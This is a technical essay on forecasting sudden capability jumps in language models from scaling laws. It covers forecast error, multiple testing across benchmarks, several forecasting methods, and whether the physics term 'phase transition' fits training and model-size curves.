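Suppose n models lie near a straight line and each score has the same independent noise σ. The standard error of a forecast for a new model at log compute x is then

SE = σ·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average log compute of the fitted models. The 1 is the noise in the new model's own score. The next term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further out we go. With four models a decade apart, the fifth is 2.5 decades from their average and the sum of squares is 5. The standard error is σ√(1 + 0.25 + 1.25), or 1.58σ.

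The straight line's forecast has a standard error of 1.92σ one decade beyond the fifth model and 2.30σ two decades beyond it. A parabola fitted to the same four models has a standard error of 2.96σ at the fifth, so a jump there has to be almost twice as large to stand out from the parabola as from the line.

The table gives the forecasts for the fifth model, with sampling error from 250 questions per model. (That error differs between models, so the 1.58 doesn't apply exactly.)

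| Score | Forecast | Actual | Residual | Standard error | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token score | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.22 | 0.043 | +5.1 |
| One-token accuracy | 1.02 | 0.94 | −0.08 | 0.033 | −2.4 |
| Log-odds of one-token accuracy | 2.63 | 2.75 | +0.13 | 0.34 | +0.4 |

Surprise depends on the scale as much as curvature does. The same model is far better than expected on one scale, clearly worse on another, and about as good as expected on a third. One of the forecasts is also impossible, because it has the model getting 102% of tokens right. A developer who saw that forecast before training the fifth model should have discarded the law that produced it.

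The surprise also depends on how σ is estimated. The table's σ includes only the error from sampling questions, not differences between training runs or any error in the shape of the law. The usual alternative is to estimate σ from the scatter of the fitted models around the line. For the ten-token score, this gives a standard error of 0.10 and lowers the surprise from 5.1 to 2.1. But most of that scatter comes from the curve's bend rather than from noise. Fitting two constants to four points also leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the estimate of σ is very unreliable. Even if the law is exactly right, the chance of a surprise above +2 is then 9%, compared with 2.3% when σ is known.

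A better standard of comparison is the errors that the same kind of law has made on other held-out models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic laws' predictions of language models' accuracy were off by 3.6 percentage points on average over 66 tasks. If such errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 4.5 points, and a score would have to exceed its forecast by 9 points to count as a two-standard-error surprise.

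### Two hundred tasks at once

Researchers usually test many tasks at once, and BIG-Bench has over 200. If 200 independent tasks each have a 2.3% chance of a surprise above +2, about five will exceed it even if the scaling law holds for all of them, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. If researchers estimate σ from the scatter of four models, the expected number rises to about 18. An article that shows only the most surprising curves from a large benchmark may therefore be showing noise.

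The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tasks. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 200 tasks, the threshold has to rise from 2 to about 3.5 standard errors, which will miss moderate jumps. Researchers who can tolerate some false alarms can instead compare the number of surprises with the number expected by chance. If 12 tasks exceed +2 and chance would produce five, around seven are probably real, although the count doesn't show which ones.

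Scores on different benchmark tasks are correlated. Ruan and colleagues found that a single weighted combination of standard benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the models they studied, so a model that is a little better overall will tend to beat its forecasts across tasks. If half the variance in the residuals is common to all 200 tasks, models still average about five false surprises, but a typical model has none or one, and about one model in 44 has more than 40. Dozens of simultaneous surprises may therefore count as only one piece of evidence.

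The number of tests also grows with every choice the researcher leaves open. Trying three scales and two cutoffs for the fitted models gives six chances per task to find a surprise. The only full remedy is to publish the formula, the scale and the threshold before the new scores exist.

### Forecasts of supposed jumps

Scaling laws fitted in advance can predict loss very accurately. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models of particle-physics data, then forecast the loss of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The worst forecast was off by 0.66%. Several groups have tried to forecast benchmark scores that start flat, but nobody has matched this accuracy.

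#### Forecasts from other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's score on a task from its scores on other tests instead of its compute. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 open models from 21 families and reduced each model's results to three weighted combinations that together explained about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-curve that converts these three numbers into a score on the target task. Within a family, the main combination rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, so it serves as a measure of scale across families.

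Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested them on 30 models with up to 75 times as much. The targets included BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. On unscrambling words and on Persian-QA, the forecasts followed the rise, with far smaller errors than forecasts based on compute. For arithmetic, too many of the fitted models were already near perfect, so they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter, and the forecasts still worked. When the task was to write words in the phonetic alphabet, the forecasts got the general rise right but not its shape.

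These were held-out tests on existing models. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts remained accurate for the emergent tasks but were somewhat inaccurate for school maths problems answered without step-by-step reasoning.

This is good evidence that several famous jumps were in line with everything else the models could do. The method is less useful as a warning, because it requires the new model's scores on the other benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists. Ruan and colleagues also tried forecasting from compute within a single model family. They concluded that this usually takes at least five models. Even then, the forecasts for each of the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, were accurate on one task and poor on another.

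A surprise against this kind of law also has a narrower meaning, because it occurs only when an ability is out of line with the model's other abilities. This is arguably closer to what people mean by a jump. A model that is better at everything, perhaps because of better training data, will not produce a surprise.

#### Forecasts from finetuned models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast a jump using only models from before it. They finetuned these models, which means they trained the finished models further, on examples of the target task. They found that finetuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, so weaker models can already do the task once finetuned, and that finetuning on more examples raises this loss further.

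They modelled the score as flat until the loss falls to a point E and as a straight line after that. The point depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants. The formula is fitted to results from many checkpoints finetuned on different amounts of data. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast for models with no finetuning.

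They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find the true starting points. On MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammatical judgement, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true starting point (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They also removed the best checkpoints from the fit to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first models past the jump had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K and about 2 on the other two tests.

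A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous, though many forecasts were much closer. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 on a set of hard programming problems, they forecast a jump 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold difference in model size, close to how far ahead the method can forecast. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. The programming forecast has never been properly tested because Meta released no larger Llama 2.

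#### Forecasts from easier versions of the test

The method with the most impressive range is benchmark hinting, introduced in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). It helps the model by showing it part of a worked solution or letting a stronger "teacher" model influence each token it writes. The amount of help is the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. Hints can reveal differences between models that score near zero without them. On GSM8K, the paper's series of models scored near zero without hints up to 10^22 FLOP, but with half the words of a solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

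They fitted one formula to all models and hint levels:

y = max(F, B + (A − B)·s(β₁x + β₂H + β₃)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is log compute, F is a floor, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Each additional unit of help, H, has the same effect as increasing compute by β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The ladder, called Delphi, has twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Using the teacher method and models of at most 10^20 FLOP, the formula forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, a thousandfold extrapolation in compute. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models up to 10^22 FLOP in the fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

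Across Delphi and four families of finished models, the simpler hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 and beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. One of the ordinary curve's failures shows why a surprise residual should be divided by the forecast's standard error. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models on competition maths, the curve forecast nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%, a miss of 88 points. Two scores near zero barely constrain an S-curve, so the forecast had an enormous standard error, and almost any result would have been compatible with it.

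All of these forecasts are for models that already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how the scores of whole families, including their largest members, changed with hints. Their main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero on the original test, so they don't show how often the method would forecast a rise that never came. The method needs a trustworthy solution to every problem, which may be hard to get for the abilities that worry people most. Still, forecasting over three orders of magnitude from models that score near the floor is considerably better than waiting for the first usable scores.

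#### Boundaries that moved

Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves that mark the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall below. The models are scored after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Since 2% of new models should score above the curve, the share that does matters more than any single residual.

They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three and tested it on the period that followed. They tested it only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the test shows whether a law holds over time, but not whether it extrapolates to larger models. The coverage error was below 2 points on four of the six benchmarks, which is less impressive than it sounds because the curve is meant to have 98% of models below it. The error therefore can't exceed +2 points,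 and an error of −2 points would mean that twice as many models as expected had scored above the curve. The average error over all six benchmarks was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

The main exception was the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark, MATH. More of the newer models beat the boundary than expected, especially in the earliest comparison, and to a lesser extent the same happened on IFEval, a test of following instructions. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard maths problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this probably reflects longer training, since the comparison fixes size and not compute. But anyone who had used the earliest maths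 curve to judge the latest models would have recorded huge surprises without any model growing larger. (Residuals from a trend in time raise different problems.)

### What a large residual can mean

A large positive residual that survives the correction for multiple testing means that the law's prediction for this model was wrong. It may indicate a new ability, but there are at least four other explanations to rule out, and they produce different evidence.

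The law may simply have the wrong shape. The easiest check is whether it would have failed earlier. On the invented ladder, a line through the first three ten-token scores forecasts 0.11 for the fourth model, which scores 0.28. Because the law had already missed by +0.16 at the fourth model, another large miss in the same direction at the fifth isn't evidence that the fifth model is unusual. A curved pattern in the residuals within the fit also suggests the wrong shape, and such a pattern led McCourt and colleagues to add their curvature term. Researchers can also try a more flexible forecaster. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a trained network given each model's earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens cut the average miss from 3.6 to 2.0 points. If a surprise disappears under such a forecaster, it probably came from the original formula.

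Miscounting a model's compute moves it sideways on the plot by the same number of decades on every task. For the straight line to explain the fifth model's ten-token score, the model's true compute would have to be about 270 times the reported figure, but to explain its one-token accuracy, it would have to be about a quarter of that figure. No single error can do both, so miscounting is ruled out as the explanation on the ladder, though it is a serious possibility in real data. Microsoft's small Phi models were far more capable than their training compute suggested, and Ruan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the count omitted the compute other models had used to write Phi's training text.

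Better data can produce much the same pattern without any accounting error. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text, and Snell and colleagues found that the second began to improve earlier on both MMLU and the common-sense test, even when they compared the two at equal loss on a separate set of text. A developer can test for this by training a few small models on the new data and refitting the law. If the small models also do better than the old law predicts, the large model's ability is still real, but it came from the data rather than from scale.

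Scoring a model both before and after post-training can separate the effect of post-training from that of scale. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training added most on the hard maths problems and on following instructions, and much less on their other four benchmarks. A surprise on a maths test that appears only after post-training is therefore weak evidence about pre-training scale. Zhang and colleagues also expect that a generally useful new method will soon lift many models from different developers and so move the whole boundary.

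An isolated spike is more suspicious. Zhang and colleagues found a modified 1-billion-parameter Llama, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83% on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks and 48% on the hard maths problems. The next-best models built on the same base reached 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but they note that such spikes can come from contamination, where test questions or close copies leak into the training data, or from tuning a model to one benchmark.

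The best check for contamination is a new test of the same skill, written after the model finished training. Without one, an older test can serve as a control. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, with scores on an older maths benchmark that all the models could have seen. If the competition questions had leaked into training data, models released after the competition should do better on it than their scores on the older benchmark would predict. Across 90 models, the difference was in that direction but small and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because later models may also have had more training on competition problems in general.

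If the surprise remains after these checks, a new ability becomes a reasonable explanation. The ability should appear on differently worded tasks that need the same skill, in the next larger model of the family, and in a second training run at the same size. The second run is the most expensive check and the one developers are most likely to skip. The Delphi results suggest that skipping it is risky. The average error of the teacher-based forecasts was 3.3 points with several runs at most of the smaller compute budgets, and 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget.

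## What a phase transition is and whether model scale produces one

A surprising result that holds up after every check suggests that the larger model works in a new way. Many papers call such a change a phase transition, but in physics the term has a stricter meaning, with a test that even a very steep curve can fail.

### Jumps, kinks and crossovers

Physicists study a phase transition by varying a control parameter, such as temperature, and measuring an order parameter, a quantity whose behaviour distinguishes one phase from another. When water boils, density can serve as the order parameter.

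In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. At 100 °C and normal pressure, water turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense, and the two phases can coexist at exactly that temperature. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the order parameter has a kink but no jump. The magnetisation of iron shrinks as the metal heats up and reaches zero at about 770 °C, and random fluctuations become very large near that point. A crossover has neither a jump nor a kink. At high enough pressure, heated water changes gradually from a dense fluid to a thin one without boiling.

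Only an infinite system can have a true jump or kink. A finite system's properties are averages over its possible states, and the weights in those averages change smoothly with temperature. So a real measurement always gives a smooth curve, and the test for a phase transition is whether that curve sharpens in a predicted way as the system grows.

Suppose a system of n parts has two phases. Moving the control parameter t past a critical value t₀ favours the second phase by an amount a(t − t₀) for each part. The probability of finding the system in the second phase is then

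p = 1 / (1 + e^(−na(t − t₀)))

This is a logistic curve with steepness na, so the range of t over which p goes from 10% to 90% is 4.4/(na). With ten times as many parts, that range is a tenth as wide. In a crossover, the range stops shrinking once the system is large enough.

All-or-nothing scoring fails this test. Here the number of tokens in the answer, L, plays the part of system size. If the loss per token falls with compute C as A·C^(−α), the expected score is exp(−L·A·C^(−α)), and going from 10% to 90% takes 1.34/α decades of compute. That width doesn't depend on L, so lengthening the answer from ten tokens to a thousand moves the rise to much larger models but still spreads it over the same number of decades.

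The test is also awkward to apply to a scaling curve, because compute is both the control parameter and the size of the system. One ladder of models gives only one curve, so there is no second width to compare. A proper test needs a second variable. For example, researchers could train models of several sizes on varying amounts of data and check whether the rise, plotted against data, narrows as the models grow. None of the experiments described below completes this test for model size, so "phase transition" is still an analogy when applied to scaling curves.

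### Copy heads, where theory supplies the quantities

The analogy becomes exact in a small enough model. *Phase Transitions in Attention* develops a theory of copy heads, which are the first half of a mechanism called an induction head. A copy head records, at each position, which token came before. The induction head needs this record to continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, it raises the probability of B after the next A.

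The theory covers a network with one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each position draws on every other. The network receives sequences of random tokens and has to output, at each position, the previous token. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences. The attention pattern is a mixture of two simpler ones:

G = c₁ · (attend to everything equally) + c₂ · (attend to the previous token)

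Each pattern is scaled to the same overall size, and the weights c₁ and c₂ are the order parameters. A large c₁ means that the network pools the whole sequence, which gives it the frequency of each token, and a large c₂ means that it copies.

The action is the negative logarithm of a pattern's probability given the training data, so the likely patterns are at its low points. One part falls as a pattern fits the data better, and this part matters more as P grows. Another part is larger for patterns that few settings of the weights would produce.

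Most transformers use softmax attention, which makes each position's attention weights add up to 1. More copying then means less pooling, so one order parameter can describe both. For sequences of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of five, the action has two low points, one for pooling and one for copying. They are equally deep at about 300 training sequences. With more sequences, the copying one is deeper, so the most probable pattern jumps from pooling to copying and the loss drops abruptly, which makes this a first-order transition.

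Linear attention, a simplified version without that constraint, behaves differently on the same task. With very little data, both order parameters are zero and the network ignores the context. With more data, c₁ rises continuously from zero in a second-order transition, which occurs at about 23 sequences in the theory but about 100 in the account of the experiments. At around 300 to 400 sequences, the network gradually shifts from pooling to copying.

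That last change is a crossover because of a symmetry. The action stays the same if both order parameters change sign. The network's state has this symmetry when both are zero and loses it at the transition by settling on one sign. The network can't lose the same symmetry twice, so the later shift to copying has no singular point, however much it changes the output.

The theory also predicts how the boundary moves. For softmax attention, the critical amount of data grows roughly as L·(ln L)² for sequences of length L, so going from 25 tokens to 50 should nearly triple it. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, followed the predicted boundary closely as the researchers varied sequence length and vocabulary. The theory also predicts that the change narrows as L grows, because the whole action is multiplied by a factor that grows with L and acts like n in the two-phase formula. The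 main experiments test where the boundary falls, but not how quickly the change narrows.

The paper seems to go too far in concluding that the first-order transition gives "no precursor signal" and that its onset is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. The theory predicts the onset from the sequence length, the vocabulary and the training settings. Extrapolating from the behaviour of networks below the boundary does fail, but even there the action has a second low point before that point becomes the deepest. A researcher who started a network in the copying state and found that it stayed there would have some warning, although this requires knowing what the new state looks like.

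The result shows that sudden, real change can occur in a transformer component. It applies to a single infinitely wide layer and random tokens, and the transition occurs as the amount of data changes. It doesn't establish whether making a model larger would also cause such a transition.

### Changes during training and changes across sizes

Real language models also form induction heads abruptly, but during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that the heads appeared in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models abruptly got better at using context, and the loss showed a small bump. When the researchers changed the architecture to make the mechanism easier to build, the transition came earlier, and one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed.

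A ladder of finished models might not show this. The smallest model on the invented ladder trains on about 18 billion tokens, so if the same window applied, all five models would have passed it long before anyone tested them.

The reverse can also happen, as Billa (2026) shows in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*. He trained small transformers of five sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and addition, each at three levels of difficulty. He counted an ability as present once accuracy stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row. Every size eventually met this threshold on all 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but larger models generally did so sooner on the hard tasks. The table shows the results for modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders) at medium difficulty.

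| Parameters (millions) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 25 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training step at which the ability appeared | 16,000 | 12,000 | 8,800 | 5,300 | 4,500 |

The apparent critical size depends on when we stop training. If we tested all five models at step 5,000, only the largest would have the ability, and we might report that it emerges at 85 million parameters. At step 10,000 the threshold would be 7.4 million, and at step 20,000 there would be no threshold.

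*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses the training step as its control parameter. It describes a document's internal representation at each layer with two numbers. The first is the distance between the document's average and that of other documents, relative to the spread among its own tokens. The second is the number of directions in which the tokens spread out. As a document passes through the layers, these numbers settle in one small region in eight trained models from five families, but mostly drift away from that region in 156 untrained networks.

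Song and colleagues then followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through 19 checkpoints. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of its deep-layer states in the trained region rose from almost zero to the vast majority. The degree to which one layer's movement carried over into the next also fell abruptly to near zero. They interpret these changes as a phase transition.

The change is striking, but the evidence for it comes from two neighbouring checkpoints in one training run, so a smooth change over a couple of hundred steps would look the same. A third quantity, the rate at which nearby paths converge, changed sign without jumping. Song and colleagues expect the overlap between the two regions to narrow in deeper networks, which is the right kind of test, but they don't report a result for it. All of this also happens within the first 0.4% of training, so it can't explain differences between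 finished models.

### Measures that need no chosen benchmark

In the copy-head theory, the order parameters follow from the symmetry of the task. Nobody has such a derivation for a large language model, and if a researcher uses a benchmark score as the order parameter, the result depends on how the benchmark is scored. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024) adapts a method from physics that doesn't require choosing an order parameter. The method compares the probability distributions of a model's text outputs at different values of a control parameter. A large statistical distance between the distributions at neighbouring values marks a possible transition. This distance can be estimated efficiently from the model's next-token probabilities.

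The invented ladder shows what this gains. Suppose we record only whether each token is right or wrong. For two models with one-token accuracies p and q, one common measure, the squared Hellinger distance, is

H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For ten independent tokens, we raise the sum of the two square roots to the tenth power.

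| Step between models (FLOP) | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^21 to 10^22 | 10^22 to 10^23 | 10^23 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in ten-token score | 0.012 | 0.070 | 0.195 | 0.260 |
| Distance between ten-token outputs | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.055 |

The outputs change most at the first step, where the score hardly moves, and least at the last, where the score climbs fastest. The distance between outputs has no peak, and so shows no sign of a transition, because it is calculated without the scoring rule that made the score accelerate.

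The method still requires choosing prompts, and an ability that matters for only a tiny share of them will barely affect the distance. A large distance also shows only that the outputs changed, not that they improved. For example, a switch to a new style of punctuation could produce a peak.

Other measures look inside the network. Billa compared five of them for their ability to give advance notice during training. The one that did best, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations use. It takes the singular values of a matrix of activations, which measure the spread along each direction, and divides them by their sum to get shares s₁, s₂ and so on. Then

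RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

If the spread is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, RankMe is k.

In every model, RankMe collapsed during the first 200 training steps and then partly recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 at every model size, which makes sense because remainders can be arranged in a circle, like hours on a clock, which needs two dimensions. The table shows how often each measure changed before the ability appeared in the smallest model.

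| Measure | What it describes | Cases in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions used by the representations | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | Spread of the gradients from single examples | About 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of the gradients across batches | About 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Curvature of the loss with respect to the weights | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the loss surface near the current weights | 0% |

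RankMe's median lead was about 700 steps. It came first less often in larger models, falling to 25% of tasks at 25 million parameters. Billa attributes this to easy tasks, which larger models learn during the initial collapse, and reports that RankMe still came first on 75% of hard tasks at that size. These two figures are inconsistent. Half of the tasks are hard, so coming first on 75% of them would make the overall figure at least 37.5%.

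A signal that something will change is also much less useful than one that identifies what will change. Billa tested whether early RankMe values could predict which of two tasks a model would learn first. The predictions were correct for 88% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, but the order of those pairs can already be predicted from the task descriptions. They were correct for 78% of pairs of hard tasks and 27% of pairs of easy tasks, which is worse than chance. For pairs whose order changed between model sizes, they were correct 26% of the time.

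The advance notice disappeared in real language models. In Pythia-160M, RankMe changed after the abilities did, and in Pythia-410M the results were mixed. In Pythia-2.8B, nothing distinctive happened around a known jump in arithmetic at about step 65,000. Billa thinks this is because his small models trained directly on the test tasks, whereas Pythia learned from general text with no boundaries between tasks. If he is right, the signal is missing in models trained on general text, which is where developers would want it. His Pythia test sets had as few as 16 examples, so noise may be part of the problem.

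*Understanding AI from the Inside* finds the same weakness across the field, where nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers studied a finished mechanism, chose a measure that tracks it, and then applied that measure to saved checkpoints. A developer waiting for an unknown ability can't choose a measure this way, because they don't know what to look for.

### Two clusters of training runs

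Among models of the same size, Zhao and colleagues found separate clusters of successful and failed runs. This resembles the coexistence of two phases at a first-order transition, and their addition experiment shows how far the resemblance goes.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. No single-layer model managed the longer sums, however wide it was, even though accuracy on the training lengths was perfect. A cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which this cluster appears to be the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result jumped only at a larger size. So there are two thresholds, the size at which a model can learn the task and the size at which it usually does, and an experiment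 with one run per size can't separate them.

Such a ladder can make gradually rising odds of success look like a jump, and it can show a jump even when scale has no effect. If there is one run at each of five sizes, and each run has a 50% chance of success, then four of the 32 equally likely patterns, or one in eight, show failures up to some size and successes from there on. Using the same random seed at every size doesn't help, because it gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes.

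A single ladder can also hide a real shift. Suppose success is impossible at the two smallest sizes and has a 20%, 40% and 60% chance at the next three. The important change comes at the third size, where the task first becomes learnable. The ladder's first success falls at the third size in 20% of cases, at the fourth in 32% and at the fifth in 29%, and in the remaining 19% it never comes. So the ladder places the threshold too high or misses it about four times out of five. For a developer worried about a dangerous ability, this is the more serious error, because another team training a model of the third size might be luckier. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that size would require 14 runs.

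A change in the success rate can also bend the curve of average accuracy. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got wider because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

If this were a first-order transition in model size, the two-phase formula would apply, and the odds would shift over a range that narrows as the system grows. In the addition experiment, the odds shift gradually over several model sizes, as they would in a small system or a crossover. To tell a small system from a crossover, we would need to vary something other than model size, and do so at several sizes. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with partly reset Qwen2.5 models comes close because it varied the share of MMLU questions in the training mixture.

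With 5% MMLU questions in the data mixture, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two clusters, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above the guessing rate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a much smaller share for the same change. So the boundary depends on both model size and data, much as in the copy-head theory. But two sizes and a handful of mixtures are too few to show whether the range of shares that produces two clusters gets narrower.

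Their grammar task fits the physical picture less well. Two clusters remained even when every hint in the training data favoured the structural rule, whereas in physics only one phase remains once the control parameter is far enough from the boundary. The average also didn't always change gradually on this task, jumping from near zero to about 80% when a tenth of the relevant sentences favoured the structural rule.

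It is unclear how much this variation matters for full-scale training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues, in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Models with deliberately reset layers, like Zhao and colleagues' versions of Qwen2.5, may be unusually sensitive to chance.

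### A claimed transition between reasoning and truthfulness

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a much bolder claim about ordinary language models. In this single-author preprint, he compares 63 base models from 16 families on two benchmarks. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, serves as his measure of reasoning. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception. He calls the ratio of the two gains the coupling:

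coupling = change in TruthfulQA / change in HellaSwag

He calculates it between neighbouring model sizes in a family. By his account, the coupling is negative in small models, so that better reasoning comes with less truthfulness, and positive above a critical size. That size ranges from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the reasoning and truthfulness scores have a correlation of −0.989. The loss of the same models follows a power law with no visible break.

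The correlation is less remarkable than it looks, because any two scores that change steadily with model size will correlate strongly across a series of models, whether or not one affects the other. Amin's permutation test rules out chance by shuffling the scores among the models, but two unrelated trends would also pass it.

It is also hard to reconcile with the claim it is meant to support. Amin puts Pythia's critical size at 3.5 billion parameters, so the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models should already be past the change of sign. But the correlation of −0.989 over all eight models leaves little room for TruthfulQA scores to have recovered. The 95% confidence interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and its upper end is larger than the largest model, so Pythia alone doesn't establish that the sign changes.

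Even if it does, this isn't a phase transition by physical standards. HellaSwag scores rise with size, so the coupling changes sign wherever TruthfulQA scores stop falling and start to rise. Every smooth U-shaped curve has such a point, and Amin acknowledges that earlier work had documented the U. His formula makes the coupling proportional to log(N/N₀), where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is the critical size, which gives a straight line through zero on a log axis, with no jump or kink. He also doesn't test whether the change sharpens as some measure of system size grows. The 60-fold range of critical sizes doesn't by itself rule out a phase transition, since different materials also melt at different temperatures, but a theory should predict each critical size.

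Amin's main independent confirmation is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Between its 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so the measured coupling was zero. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and if we treat the two results as separate samples, the coupling is 0.00 ± 0.16, which is compatible with either sign. Amin also used OLMo to set the constant in his formula for the boundary, so OLMo's position on that boundary is not independent evidence for the formula.

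He also treats families that don't show the pattern as support. The five Qwen3 models show no change of sign, which he says is because better training data moved the critical size below the smallest model. That may be true, but his list of results that would weaken his claim includes a family of five or more models with no change of sign over a wide enough range.

To show that narrow networks cause the conflict, Amin divides both benchmark scores by the model's width, the number of values in its internal representation of each token. The Pythia correlation then flips from −0.989 to +0.963. He concedes that dividing bounded scores by a shared growing number can create a spurious positive correlation. Suppose width grows tenfold across a series of models while one score rises from 30 to 60 and the other falls from 30 to 22. After the division, the first goes from 30 to 6 and the second from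 30 to 2.2, so the scores now fall together and correlate positively.

Amin offers measurements inside three Pythia models as evidence that avoids this problem. He compares the average internal representations of 16 reasoning prompts and 16 truthfulness prompts, and also calls their similarity "coupling". In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. In the 410-million and 2.8-billion models, it rose at the output layer. But similar representations don't imply that gains on one benchmark bring gains on the other. Amin also describes the 1-billion model as being at the transition and the 2.8-billion model as above it, although he estimates the critical size at 3.5 billion parameters.

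More modestly, it may well be true that in several older model families trained on web text, truthfulness scores fell with size before they recovered, and that the loss did not show this. A developer choosing between small models could use that finding without relying on any physics.

A companion preprint, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), extends the claim to a "cascade" of further transitions. The second, at 30 to 72 billion parameters, is a drop in the similarity of internal representations. The third is measured with tests of science questions and instruction-following instead of the original benchmarks. Because the order parameter changes each time, we can't say that one system is passing through successive phases. The evidence for the third transition is also only a handful of mostly self-reported scores. Amin compares a few frontier models with a predicted boundary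 and finds one above it, one clearly below it and one within 0.1 percentage points of it. He interprets this mixture as a sign that a transition is in progress.

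## Whether the measures agree across benchmarks and model families

Amin's method gives critical sizes that differ by a factor of 60 between model families on the same two benchmarks. The families may differ that much, or the result may reflect quirks of the particular models tested in each family. Any of the measures discussed so far could have this problem. Applying them to other models and benchmarks would show which results stay the same.

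### What stability would require

A stable result about a jump would have to meet three conditions:

1. If a measure flags a task in one model family, it also flags that task in another.
2. On some common axis, the jump falls at about the same place in both families.
3. The result survives removing any one model and changing how the data points are weighted.

Agreement between model families on which tasks jump is evidence for a measure only if it exceeds chance. Suppose a measure flags 20 of the same 200 tasks in each of two families. If the flags were random, about two tasks would appear on both lists. An overlap of ten would be far more than chance would produce, but it could still come from the scoring rule, because scores on an exact-match task with long answers can bend upwards in every family. Agreement between families therefore shows that a measure is repeatable, but not what it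 is measuring.

Training compute is a poor common axis, since GPT-3 and LaMDA began to do arithmetic at compute levels a factor of five apart.

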